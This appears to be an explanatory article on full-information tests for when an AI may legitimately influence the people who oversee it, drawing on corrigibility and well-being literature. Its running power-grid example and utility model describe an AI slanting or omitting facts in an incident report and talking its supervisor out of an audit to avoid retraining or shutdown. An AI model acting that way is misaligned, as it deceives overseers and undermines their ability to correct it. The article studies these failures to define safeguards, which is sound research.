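# Full-information tests of legitimate influence on AI overseers

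## Why an AI's influence on its overseers needs a test

A full-information test is a proposed standard for judging how an artificial intelligence (AI) system may influence the people who supervise it. Supervisors rely on the system for much of what they know about it, so it shapes their decisions even if no one intends it to. Under the test, this influence is acceptable if supervisors make the decisions they would have made knowing all the relevant facts. The idea comes from research on AI systems that accept correction and from older theories in moral philosophy that explain what is good for a person in terms of what that person would want with full information.

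An overseer is a person or group with the authority to correct, retrain, restrict or shut down an AI system, such as an engineer on shift or a company's safety committee. A correction decision is the overseer's choice of whether and how to do any of these things, including the choice to leave the system alone. Overseers need this authority partly because developers may give a system the wrong goals. Hudson (2025) points out another reason in *Corrigibility Transformation*: developers' preferences may change after deployment. This can happen even when the AI works as intended, for example if it helps moral philosophers make progress. If corrections go through, developers can repair their mistakes and do not have to succeed on the first attempt.

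Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction without resisting it or manipulating the people who decide on it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) with four minimum demands. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them to the programmers. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

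Later writers have defined corrigibility more narrowly or more broadly. Hudson defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes requested through designated channels. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word as broadly as he can, to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about its behaviour and make better decisions. AI companies now include similar requirements in their own documents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts first the requirement of "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI".

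### A power grid and a decision due on Friday

Suppose an AI manages a regional power grid, and on Monday part of the region loses electricity for several hours. The AI's supervisor, an engineer at the grid company, must decide by Friday whether to shut the AI down and retrain it. The AI writes the incident report from a log of 40,000 entries, nearly all of them routine and only a handful of which help explain the outage.

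The supervisor could read the log herself, but at ten seconds an entry that would take about 111 hours, which is more time than she has even if she works around the clock. In practice, she will decide based on the report and whatever else she thinks to check.

Both choices carry risk. If the fault lies in the AI and she leaves it running, the next outage may be worse. But somebody has to run the grid while the AI is off, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a system in charge of an electricity network as its example of one that may be dangerous to switch off directly. So it isn't obvious that she should switch the AI off when in doubt.

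### Defeating the off switch without touching it

An off switch protects people only if someone decides to use it. Soares and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable system could disable the shutdown code, physically prevent anyone from pressing the button, or psychologically manipulate the programmers into not pressing it. Steven Byrnes (2026) observes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that an AI that disables its button and an AI that talks a human out of wanting to press it both go against what people normally mean by corrigibility. In the grid case, the AI could keep people from using the switch by blaming a storm-damaged line in a report, while the switch and every other safeguard stayed in working order all week.

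Nobody has to program such behaviour deliberately. Soares and colleagues show how it can arise in a small model, in which an agent maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). The agent acts, the programmers then press the button or do not, and the agent acts again, shutting down if they pressed. Let the agent's honest first action be worth *v* to it if the button stays unpressed. A misleading first action is worth slightly less, *v* − χ, because misleading people takes some effort, but it raises the probability of an unpressed button from *p* to *p* + δ. Shutting down is worth *c*. The misleading action then has the higher expected score whenever

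δ(*v* − χ − *c*) > *p*χ.

The left side is the agent's gain from a higher chance of staying on. The right side is the effort it wastes when nobody would have shut it down anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers for the grid, that continued operation is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, the effort of misleading subtracts 5, and a slanted report raises the chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. The gain is 0.4 × 95 = 38 and the wasted effort is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent does much better by misleading the supervisor.

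One could raise *c*, crediting the agent for being shut down. But if *c* is too high, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, possibly by doing harm to alarm its programmers. The natural fix is to balance the two payoffs so that the agent is indifferent to the button. Carey and Everitt describe a case where even that fails. A human is equally likely to want the AI on or off, and without manipulation asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. The AI gets a higher reward if it manipulates the human, whatever instruction follows, so it manipulates them and then obeys the instruction. Sometimes the human wanted a shutdown but no longer asks for it, and the average result is a loss for the human.

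That example lacks the condition that Carey and Everitt call vigilance. A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, stopping the system has a better expected result than letting it continue. An obedient system shuts down when the human tells it to, but this is of little use if a clever report has left the supervisor no longer vigilant.

Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties for deception and manipulation to the agent's utility function, but thought the approach generally unsatisfactory. The agent would still have an incentive to influence the programmers' beliefs, so it would look for exotic methods that fall outside the definition of "deception". If the grid company penalises false statements, the AI does better with a true but misleading chart. If the company then penalises misleading charts, the AI can still influence readers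 through the order of its paragraphs. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) gives the example of a valet who chooses which family photographs an ageing billionaire sees before writing his will. Armstrong grants that some techniques, such as threats and trickery, are easy to recognise as bad. But he argues that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden behaviours would be complete.

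### Why a ban on all influence fails

Forbidding all influence would avoid the need for a complete list, but it would also keep useful information from the overseer. The AI would have to leave her decision exactly as it would have been had the AI done nothing. In the grid example, it could not write an incident report, so the supervisor would have only the raw log. On Friday she would either act on whatever she suspected on Monday or shut the system down to be safe. Carey and Everitt note that a human with very little information can still be vigilant, for instance by always requesting shutdown, but that more information about what the system will do helps the human to be vigilant with fewer shutdowns. Avoiding unnecessary shutdowns is especially important where they endanger the electricity supply.

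A total ban on influence also contradicts corrigibility itself. Telling the programmers that a shutdown button has broken is influence, and it is meant to make them act. The same is true of most of what Christiano wants from a corrigible system. Influence that makes a shutdown less likely isn't necessarily suspect either. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to ensure that a new subagent is corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible.

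A milder rule, under which the AI may supply facts but never change what the overseer wants, would block useful information, because facts often change what people want. Suppose the supervisor starts the week wanting to retrain the AI. She then learns that a maintenance crew had miswired a sensor and that the AI responded sensibly to the false readings. Now she wants the sensor fixed and the AI left running. The rule would have stopped the AI from telling her about the sensor. It would also have stopped the AI from warning her that a contractor had doctored the maintenance records, so it would protect other people's deceptions too.

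Byrnes makes this point against a stopgap proposed by Max Harms, another writer on corrigibility, which would penalize an AI for any difference between a human's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms had conceded that the penalty would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought he had conceded too little, since plain factual information can change what a person wants, though Byrnes later added that he may have overstated the objection. The objection seems sound enough in the grid case. Even if the supervisor's deepest values stayed fixed, the AI's report affects her plans, including her decision about whether to correct the AI.

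A subtler rule allows the AI to inform the overseer as long as it has no stake in what she concludes. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation fairly well, but he rejects it. He argues that to explain something new and unintuitive, a teacher has to care whether the listener understands, so that the teacher notices confusion and looks for a better explanation. That already means trying to bring about a particular state of mind. Carey and Everitt find a similar problem with causal indifference, a design under which an agent prepares for every instruction but does not try to affect which one it gets. Such an agent has no incentive to inform the human properly. A grid AI built this way could hand over an accurate report that no human can follow without lowering its score.

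So overseers need some kinds of influence and need protection from other kinds. Everyday vocabulary doesn't help much in telling them apart. As Byrnes observes, people tend to say "counsel" when an interaction seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad, and philosophers dispute how to define manipulation.

### The test in one sentence

The full-information test is the proposal that an AI's influence on a correction decision is acceptable if the overseer's verdict matches their informed verdict. The informed verdict is the one they would reach if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. The supervisor's informed verdict is whatever she would decide on Friday if she knew the relevant facts and thought them through.

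Suppose the few important entries show that the AI overrode a temperature alarm on a transformer shortly before the transformer failed, and that the supervisor would choose retraining if she saw them. If the AI blames the storm in its report and she keeps the system running as a result, its influence is unacceptable because she would have decided differently after seeing the entries. If the AI opens the report with the override and she chooses retraining, its influence passes the test, even though the AI changed her mind and chose its words so that she would understand the point. Omitting the override fails for the same reason as blaming the storm if it leads her to keep the system running.

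If the full facts in the miswired sensor case do clear the AI, the report that saves it from retraining is the acceptable one. The test has no presumption in favour of shutdown or against influence that suits the AI.

Much of the test's appeal is that it compares two verdicts, so the company doesn't have to list charts, tones of voice and paragraph orders. It applies equally to a plain lie and to a persuasive technique that nobody has thought of yet. The test also partly explains why informing and deceiving seem so different when both change minds. Information usually brings people closer to what they would think if they knew more, while deception usually takes them further away.

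The test can be stated in one short sentence, but it depends on a few words that need explaining. Which of the 40,000 entries are relevant, and who decides? If the supervisor could take in all of them, would she judge better, or would she lose track of the important ones? Should the company ask what a fully informed supervisor would do in her own position, or what she would advise the real, less informed supervisor to do? Can the AI steer the real supervisor toward the decision it prefers by choosing which true things to tell her? What if learning a certain fact would change what she cares about, so that the informed supervisor judges by different standards from the real one? Should the report leave out some true facts, such as a weak point in the grid that a saboteur could use? If the AI frightens her into the right decision, has it done anything wrong? And if nobody at the company knows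 on Friday what the informed supervisor would decide, how could anyone check whether the AI passes the test?

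## The versions of the test proposed for AI systems

Researchers have proposed several standards similar to the full-information test for AI systems, mostly in online essays and their comments. Nearly all compare what a person ends up thinking with what that person would think in some better position. They differ in what counts as a better position and in whether they apply to the person's conclusion or the AI's behaviour.

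### Judging influence by where the person ends up

The simplest case in Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* is a valet who picks the photographs that an ageing billionaire sees before writing his will. The billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and has no time to go through every album. The valet can sway the will in favor of one grandnephew by putting a few charming pictures of him on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection. An even better one would ask which criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose representative photographs that bear on them.

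In a harder version of Armstrong's case, the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that his employer also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, whether he should select for flattery anyway if coaxing fails, and what he should do if only manipulative techniques would get the billionaire to admit the truth. In another variant, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but he has a badly distorted picture of what he was like then. Keeping him in control could mean obeying the man he is now, the man he used to be, or the man he wrongly thinks he used to be.

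Next, the billionaire decides to give the money to a good charity. He has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), get him to focus on administrative costs, or appeal to his emotions. All three fit the billionaire's current values, so the valet's teaching will partly create the standards by which the billionaire judges charities.

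Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, because a gentle method can lead a person to the same result as a crude one. This means comparing what the AI has led the human to do, believe or value with an idealised version of that outcome, which requires the AI to work out what the human truly values. Armstrong allows two shortcuts. The AI could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, or it could learn how the person's values depend on some piece of evidence without knowing the evidence, as when someone should value whatever is in a locked safe. Even so, he thinks the AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing human values, and a designer who had got that far could have the AI pursue those values directly. He still sees a use for weaker forms of corrigibility, such as accurate answers, while people are working out what a powerful AI should aim for.

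This conclusion fits the charity case better than the power grid case. The grid supervisor knows roughly what she wants, which is a steady electricity supply and a system that responds to alarms. To find her informed verdict, the AI has to predict what she would decide after seeing a handful of log entries, which doesn't require a general theory of human values. Armstrong says that the problem matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. A committee deciding what values to give the next version of an AI is much closer to the billionaire choosing a charity.

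### Judging what the AI is trying to do

Replying to Armstrong in the comments, Christiano imagines his AI having a conversation with him in order to make him value X. If someone asked him beforehand whether he wanted his AI to do this without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. He therefore thinks one can ask what the AI is trying to achieve, or how some idealised process of deliberation would judge its actions, and need not define corrigibility by surface features or long-term outcomes.

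He also sketches an experiment in which the overseer asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the AI says it wants the overseer to believe X, the overseer tells it to stop. If it gives a misleading answer, the overseer can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. An AI could get through many rounds of this only by telling elaborate, consistent lies. Christiano thinks the difference between lying this way and behaving corrigibly is sharp enough to support a definition, even if nobody runs the experiment in most cases.

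Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, applied the same idea to the charity example. In Shah's view, an AI is corrigible if it talks about administrative costs because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does so because charities would then be easier for it to evaluate. Both AIs could use the same words and bring the billionaire to the same conclusion. Shah adds that the AI would ideally list the approaches that would convince the billionaire and ask him which he would endorse.

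Armstrong called Christiano's version better than any he had seen, but he pointed out that truthful answers can easily mislead. If the billionaire asks the photo-picking AI what it is trying to achieve, it could truthfully reply that it is helping him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the AI should answer to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is after it. The same question about changing values arises for the outcome version.

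An advantage of Christiano's approach is that the idealised judge doesn't need to know the right verdict. The judge could condemn a report written to hide the alarm override without settling whether the supervisor should retrain the AI. But the judge must know what the AI knew when it wrote the report. To find that out, the supervisor has only the log, which she can't finish reading, and the AI's own account.

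### Finding out what the AI knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond by operating many machines. Part of the AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to understand. If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the video may look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

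Yet the AI could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without somehow representing the tampering. In that sense it "knows" facts that the camera doesn't show and that would change people's evaluation if they learned them. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and ask how to train the AI to report it. In the grid case, the override is such a fact if the supervisor hasn't found it in the log.

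The obvious approach is to add a question-answering component, called the reporter, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answers, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. But a reporter that worked out what a human would conclude from the video, and gave that as its answer, would do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the human simulator. Its answers are correct in easy situations, because the humans are, but when a plan has fooled the camera, it reports that the diamond is safe. A grid AI with such a reporter would blame the storm whenever the supervisor would have done so herself, and she would take its answer as confirmation even though it was only a prediction of her own uninformed opinion.

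Christiano and colleagues address only a narrow version of the problem, in which the AI must answer questions that are unambiguous in terms people already use. If someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical-looking one, the AI must not explain that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if people could argue about what counts as the same chair. But if the overseers think that miasma causes flu and the AI has a model of viruses, it doesn't have to teach them about germs. The grid supervisor could therefore use narrow elicitation to learn that the AI had overridden an alarm. She would not learn whether retraining was a good idea, or whether the report had influenced her in a way she would object to.

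Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how the variables in a situation affect one another, what an agent can observe when it makes a decision, and what it gets rewarded for. A variable *Y* is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, and then their feedback can't depend on it directly. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of *Y*. An answer *y* is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable, given what it observes:

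Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

Here Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability under the agent's own model of the world, and *o* is what the agent observes. If the grid AI thinks it 70% likely that its override caused the outage and 30% likely that the storm did, the honest answer is that the override did, even if the storm was to blame. Friedl and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent's honest and truthful answers are the same.

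Friedl and colleagues prove two results against relying on rewards for true answers to train an honest agent. Both concern agents that earn the highest possible reward under every change of conditions the paper covers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern in them, every such agent will give the answers the evaluator believes rather than the honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator believes. For example, if an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in training as working or faulty, an agent that predicts whether the code works and an agent that predicts the engineer's label will both get a perfect score. Their answers will differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

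The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the second result, which is that training may go wrong, not that it must. The result also covers only training strategies that don't favor some equally capable agents over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might give better feedback by using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. But they assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so the real problem may be harder. At the least, the grid company can't assume that an AI trained on outages its engineers understand will be honest about the ones they don't.

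### A chain of future selves

Even if an AI answers narrow questions honestly, someone must still decide how to use the answers. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest delegating that decision step by step. A person uses the AI's honest answers to examine possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one whose decisions they trust most. For example, they might prefer the version who got dinner to the one who missed it. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and this repeats for many steps, with the option of handing over to somebody wiser. The AI predicts what the last delegate would think of each action and chooses accordingly.

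This resembles a full-information test that also explains how the person becomes informed. Each person in the chain trusts the next, so nobody has to imagine a supervisor who suddenly knows everything. For a decision due on Friday, a short chain might be enough, perhaps ending with the supervisor on Thursday evening, after a night's sleep and an afternoon of asking the AI questions. The chain in the appendix is much longer because it is meant to judge the distant future. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors could add up and that it isn't clear the process leads to a good outcome. They reply that people already live this way, since what someone does today affects who they will be tomorrow. They offer the scheme as an illustration, not a precise definition.

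The chain is vulnerable to influence that nobody in it can detect. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI judges the outcome by what the viewer concludes after deliberation, the paperclips count as a success.

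The proposed defence relies on such effects being rare. Before watching, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see, and after almost any of the others they would think that a world of paperclips would be bad. So the AI should consider what the person would conclude on average, across possible futures that look equally good to them in advance. It can do this without knowing how the advertisement works or that manipulation has occurred. Similarly, suppose the grid AI could arrange its report in 20 ways that look equally sensible to the supervisor beforehand. If 19 of them would lead her to retrain the AI and one would lead her to keep it running, the AI shouldn't treat her reaction to that one as her considered view.

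Averaging requires some way of weighting the possibilities. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of an AI that can change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs by giving them certain experiences. If the experiences push equally in both directions, the average leaves the person about where they started. If one powerful experience would make them care more about cats and none would do the same for dogs, the average depends on how much probability that experience is given.

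Christiano and colleagues themselves raise further difficulties. The AI would have to say what people would have concluded if it, or some adversary, had acted differently, and they are unsure whether a solution to the narrow problem would provide such answers. The average can also be wrong. If people slowly go crazy in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in something like the normal one, averaging over atmospheres would favour the conclusions of people who had gone crazy. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a presumption that arguments can overturn, such as the argument that humans are adapted to normal air. They refuse to presume in favour of whatever would happen without the AI's involvement, because other sophisticated manipulators may already be influencing people in that case.

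### What the person would have valued, and what they would conclude

Harms relies on such a baseline for his penalty on changing a person's values in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). In reply to Byrnes's objection about plain facts, he said he meant terminal values, the things a person cares about for their own sake. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, so that he drops his plan to go there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it is counteracting some other pressure on his values. Harms also gives the example of a drive home on which he planned to go through a small town, found that an accident had closed the road, and took a detour, which changed his plan but not his values.

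The reply answers part of the objection. In the grid case, the AI could tell the supervisor about a miswired sensor, since this would change her plan but not what she cares about. But believing a lie about the storm wouldn't change what she cares about either, so comparing her terminal values can't distinguish the two influences. Harms's wider proposal also takes account of how far people's own actions shape the world, which might rule out the lie.

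In May 2026 Byrnes considered a different baseline: what the person would eventually figure out on their own, given infinite time and good circumstances for reflection. An AI is then manipulating someone if it pushes them away from the conclusions they would reach this way, and providing counsel if it pushes them towards those conclusions. By this test, the lie about the storm is manipulation and the warning about the sensor is counsel. The stories about pigs could also be counsel, if Harms would come to care more about pigs after ideal reflection.

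Byrnes calls the idea worth considering but lists several doubts, which he says he hasn't thought about much. The result of reflection may not be well defined. A person given infinite time might go crazy, in which case the reflection would need some other stopping point. He asks whether anyone would be happy with the result, and for what fraction of the population ideal reflection would lead to true beliefs. He also suspects that an AI with this aim might not be corrigible now. If it predicted that its overseer would reject a correction after enough thought, it might resist that correction even though she wants it today. He wonders whether the idea defines manipulation at all or amounts to a different goal for AI, closer to learning human values, which is much like what Armstrong concluded in 2018. Byrnes also has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motive, so the proposal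 doesn't solve the engineering problem he is working on.

His baseline also differs from the full-information test in that it gives the person infinite time to think, but not necessarily the facts. Without access to the log, the grid supervisor might never discover the override, however long she thought. In the full-information test, she already has the facts and only needs to reason well about them.

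### The test in symbols

Let *V*(*K*) be the verdict the overseer would reach if she had knowledge *K* and reasoned well about it. Let *F* be the relevant facts, so that *V*(*F*) is her informed verdict. Let *m* be the AI's influence, *a* the verdict she actually gives after it, and *b* the verdict she would have given without it. Even if *K* is everything she knows after the AI's influence, *a* may differ from *V*(*K*), because a report can frighten or tire her as well as inform her, and she may then not reason well.

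In the simplest reading, the influence is acceptable when the verdicts match:

*a* = *V*(*F*).

"Acceptable if they match" makes a match sufficient, but anyone who rejects the storm report because the verdicts differ is also treating a match as necessary. Armstrong needs it to be both because he offers a comparison of outcomes as a definition, though he would also let designers forbid certain methods. Replacing *V*(*F*) with a set of verdicts and requiring *a* to belong to it would allow for his range of acceptable outcomes. This would help if an informed supervisor could reasonably choose either to retrain the AI or to restrict it tightly.

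Byrnes's proposal suggests a reading that looks at the direction of the change. With *d* as some measure of distance between verdicts, the influence has to bring the overseer closer to her informed verdict:

*d*(*a*, *V*(*F*)) < *d*(*b*, *V*(*F*)).

Someone has to decide how far apart the possible verdicts are, for example how far restricting the AI is from retraining it. One way to avoid this is to measure the change in the probability that the supervisor chooses what she would choose if fully informed. Suppose her informed verdict is to retrain the AI, and an honest but incomplete report raises the chance that she does so from 20% to 60%. The report has moved her towards her informed verdict even if she ends up keeping the AI running, which doesn't match it. If she would have chosen retraining without the report, her decision matches her informed verdict, but the report has brought her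 no closer to it. Byrnes tentatively proposes that influence is counsel if and only if it moves someone towards the ideal, and manipulation if and only if it moves them away from it. He doesn't say how to classify influence that makes no difference.

The third reading asks whether the informed overseer would approve of the influence itself. Let *A*(*K*, *m*) = 1 if an overseer with knowledge *K* approves of the AI using *m* on her, and 0 if she does not. The requirement is

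*A*(*F*\*, *m*) = 1,

where *F*\* contains the relevant facts and also the truth about why the AI chose *m* and how it worked. The verdict on retraining does not appear in the formula. An informed supervisor could approve of a careful report that happened to leave her with the wrong conclusion, and she could object to a trick that led her to the right one. This is close to Christiano's suggestion of an idealised process that judges the AI's actions. He hoped to build a definition along these lines, which would make approval both necessary and sufficient, but he offered only a sketch. The chain of future selves also ends with someone judging the AI's action, though that person may be very different from an informed version of today's overseer.

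A stricter reading requires the reasons to match as well. If *R*(*a*) is the set of reasons on which the overseer actually decides, and *R*(*F*) is the set on which she would decide if informed, then

*a* = *V*(*F*) and *R*(*a*) ⊆ *R*(*F*).

The supervisor must have at least one, though not necessarily all, of the reasons her informed self would have, and she must not rely on a false or irrelevant one. Without the first requirement, a decision made by a lucky coin toss would pass. None of these writers states the condition in this form, though Armstrong comes nearest, because he compares what people believe as well as what they do. The condition is meant as a necessary addition to the match. It would be harder to defend as sufficient, because the AI might falsely tell the supervisor that her manager had ordered her to read the page about the override. She could then retrain the AI for exactly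 the right reason, even though a lie had led her to read the page.

The table shows the combinations of the AI's means and the supervisor's verdict in the case of the overridden alarm. Her informed verdict in that case is to retrain. The AI's means count as honest here if it states only what it believes.

| | Verdict matches: she retrains the AI | Verdict does not match: she keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
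| **Honest means** | The report opens with the override and explains how it led to the transformer failure. | Every statement is true, but the report opens with the storm and mentions the override on the last page. |
| **Dishonest means** | The report leaves out the override and frightens her with an invented forecast of worse outages. | The report blames a storm-damaged line and leaves out the override. |

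If the supervisor's verdict only has to match the one she would reach with full information, the invented forecast is acceptable and the entirely true report that opens with the storm is not. If her reasons have to match too, the forecast fails, because an informed supervisor would not rely on a made-up forecast. If the standard is her approval, the answer depends on whether she would mind, once she knew everything, that the AI had frightened her with a lie.

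## What the informed overseer would do, and what they would advise

The idea of asking what a better-informed version of a person would think comes from philosophical theories of well-being. The simplest desire-based theory says that a thing is good for a person if they want it. This often gives the wrong answer. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. The theory also leaves out things that people would enjoy but have never tried, such as pineapple.

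Full-information theories ask what a person would want if they knew more. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, gave an early version in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that if "good" has to do with desire, it must refer to what a person would desire if they thought they could attain it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The woman would have to foresee both that the marriage would fail and how living in it would feel.

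This approach runs into difficulty when information turns someone into a very different person. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants to work on a hard mathematical problem, but we can learn very little from this about what would make the labourer's life go well.

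Peter Railton (1986) avoids this in *Moral Realism* by changing the question. He imagines giving an actual person, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and the relevant laws of nature. The resulting person, A+, makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. We then ask A+ to imagine being in A's actual condition and surroundings, and to tell us what he "would want his non-idealized self A to want" and pursue there. The facts about A that lead A+ to his answer give A what Railton calls an objective interest. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

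Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton relies here on desires about desires, unlike Sidgwick and Richard Brandt, a later full-information theorist.

### An audit that the informed supervisor would not order

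An AI company that adopts a full-information test has to choose between the same two questions. It can ask what the overseer's ideal self, an informed version of her, would decide in her own informed position. Or it can ask what that informed version, acting as her ideal advisor, would tell the actual, less informed overseer to decide.

Suppose that on Wednesday the supervisor of the power grid considers paying an outside firm to audit the AI. A dozen engineers could read all 40,000 log entries in a little over nine hours each, so she would have their findings before Friday. The AI persuades her that the audit would be a waste of money.

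Her ideal self wouldn't order the audit either, because she already knows everything the engineers could find. Their decisions match, so the AI's influence passes a test based on the ideal self, even if the log contains the alarm override. Railton makes the same point in a footnote, where he says that A+ wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to get, but might want to want more if he were in A's place.

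The company could reply that it will apply the test only to Friday's decision. That would catch the AI in this case if she then kept it running despite the override. But much of an overseer's work is deciding what to check, and an ideal self has no reason to check anything, so her choices are a poor guide for someone who still has to find things out.

Some invented numbers show how an advisor would approach the audit. Let the audit cost 2. Leaving a faulty AI in charge costs 50, retraining a sound one costs 20, and the right decision costs nothing extra. Given what she knows on Wednesday, the supervisor thinks it 20% likely that the AI is at fault. Her expected losses are:

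- keep the AI running: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- retrain it: 0.8 × 20 = 16
- order the audit, then decide: 2

So without an audit, she will keep the AI running. An advisor who knows that the AI is at fault tells her to order the audit, because she would lose 2 with it and 50 without it.

If the log clears the AI, the same advisor gives the opposite advice, because the supervisor will make the right decision anyway and the audit would cost 2 and gain nothing. A test based on this advisor therefore passes an AI that talks its supervisor out of an audit whenever the audit would have cleared it. But on Wednesday the supervisor can't tell whether the audit would clear the AI, and a faulty AI could make the same speech.

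Railton's own advisor uses hindsight in this way. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids rather than a visit to a doctor who could diagnose him. This makes sense in a theory of what is good for Lonnie, since the fluids will help him whether or not he knows he is dehydrated. A supervisor deciding what to check is better served by an advisor who sets the result aside and asks what someone in her position should do. This advisor compares an expected loss of 10 with a loss of 2, and recommends the audit in either case.

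| What the log shows | Ideal self, choosing for herself | Advisor who uses hindsight | Advisor who sets the result aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is at fault | No audit | Audit | Audit |
| The AI is not at fault | No audit | No audit | Audit |

An AI can still save its supervisor the cost of an audit by giving her evidence. Suppose it directs her to a miswired sensor, she confirms the wiring with the maintenance crew, and her estimate of the probability that the AI is at fault reasonably falls from 20% to 2%. The expected loss from leaving it running is now 0.02 × 50 = 1, less than the price of the audit. The advisor who sets aside the audit's result would now agree that the supervisor should skip the audit. But this advisor is no longer fully informed in the ordinary sense, because she ignores the fact that matters most. So full information can be the wrong standard for deciding whether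 to investigate.

### What the advisor may ask of her

Even for Friday's decision, an advisor who knows everything may not be a good one. Shemmer argues that nothing in Railton's definition makes the informed self care about the actual one. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that desire reflects the man's own goals and isn't evidence that more cleaning would be good for the neighbour. Likewise, if someone's informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the actual self. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent is the obvious repair, but it would make the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

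Railton's wording suggests a different repair. The advisor considers what to want if he were to find himself in A's circumstances, so we could imagine that he will turn back into A right after giving his advice and have to live with the result. This gives Lonnie-Plus a good reason to care about Lonnie's stomach. The repair is less reassuring in the grid case, where an advisor about to become the supervisor again might think first about her career.

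The definition also leaves open how the advisor may treat a person's weaknesses. In the rest of Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and notices a familiar sign for 7-Up in a shop window. He drinks several bottles, recovers, and gradually acquires a taste for clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they help. Railton counts this as a way for Lonnie to come to want what is good for him. Lonnie-Plus, who knows about Lonnie's weakness for familiar brands, could be glad of it and want it to continue.

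That seems harmless when the subject is soda, but an advisor who knew that the supervisor panics at large casualty figures might, for the same reason, want the AI to show her inflated ones. Allowing for a weakness is different from exploiting it. If she loses concentration after 20 pages, a short report helps her judge well, whereas the inflated figures work only because she judges badly. Railton's definition does not distinguish these cases, so a company using the advisor version would have to add the distinction itself.

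Instead of recommending an audit, a hindsight advisor could simply tell the supervisor to retrain the AI, without giving a reason, and save the effort of auditing it. Shemmer offers a way to resist this. He imagines someone whose informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self now wants the actual self to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint. Shemmer therefore proposes that an advisor should give only advice that the person could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. The person need not understand the justification, but someone they have good reason to trust must be able to. Advice that fails this condition "becomes an imposition", though Shemmer allows exceptions where the advisor can justify the loss of autonomy.

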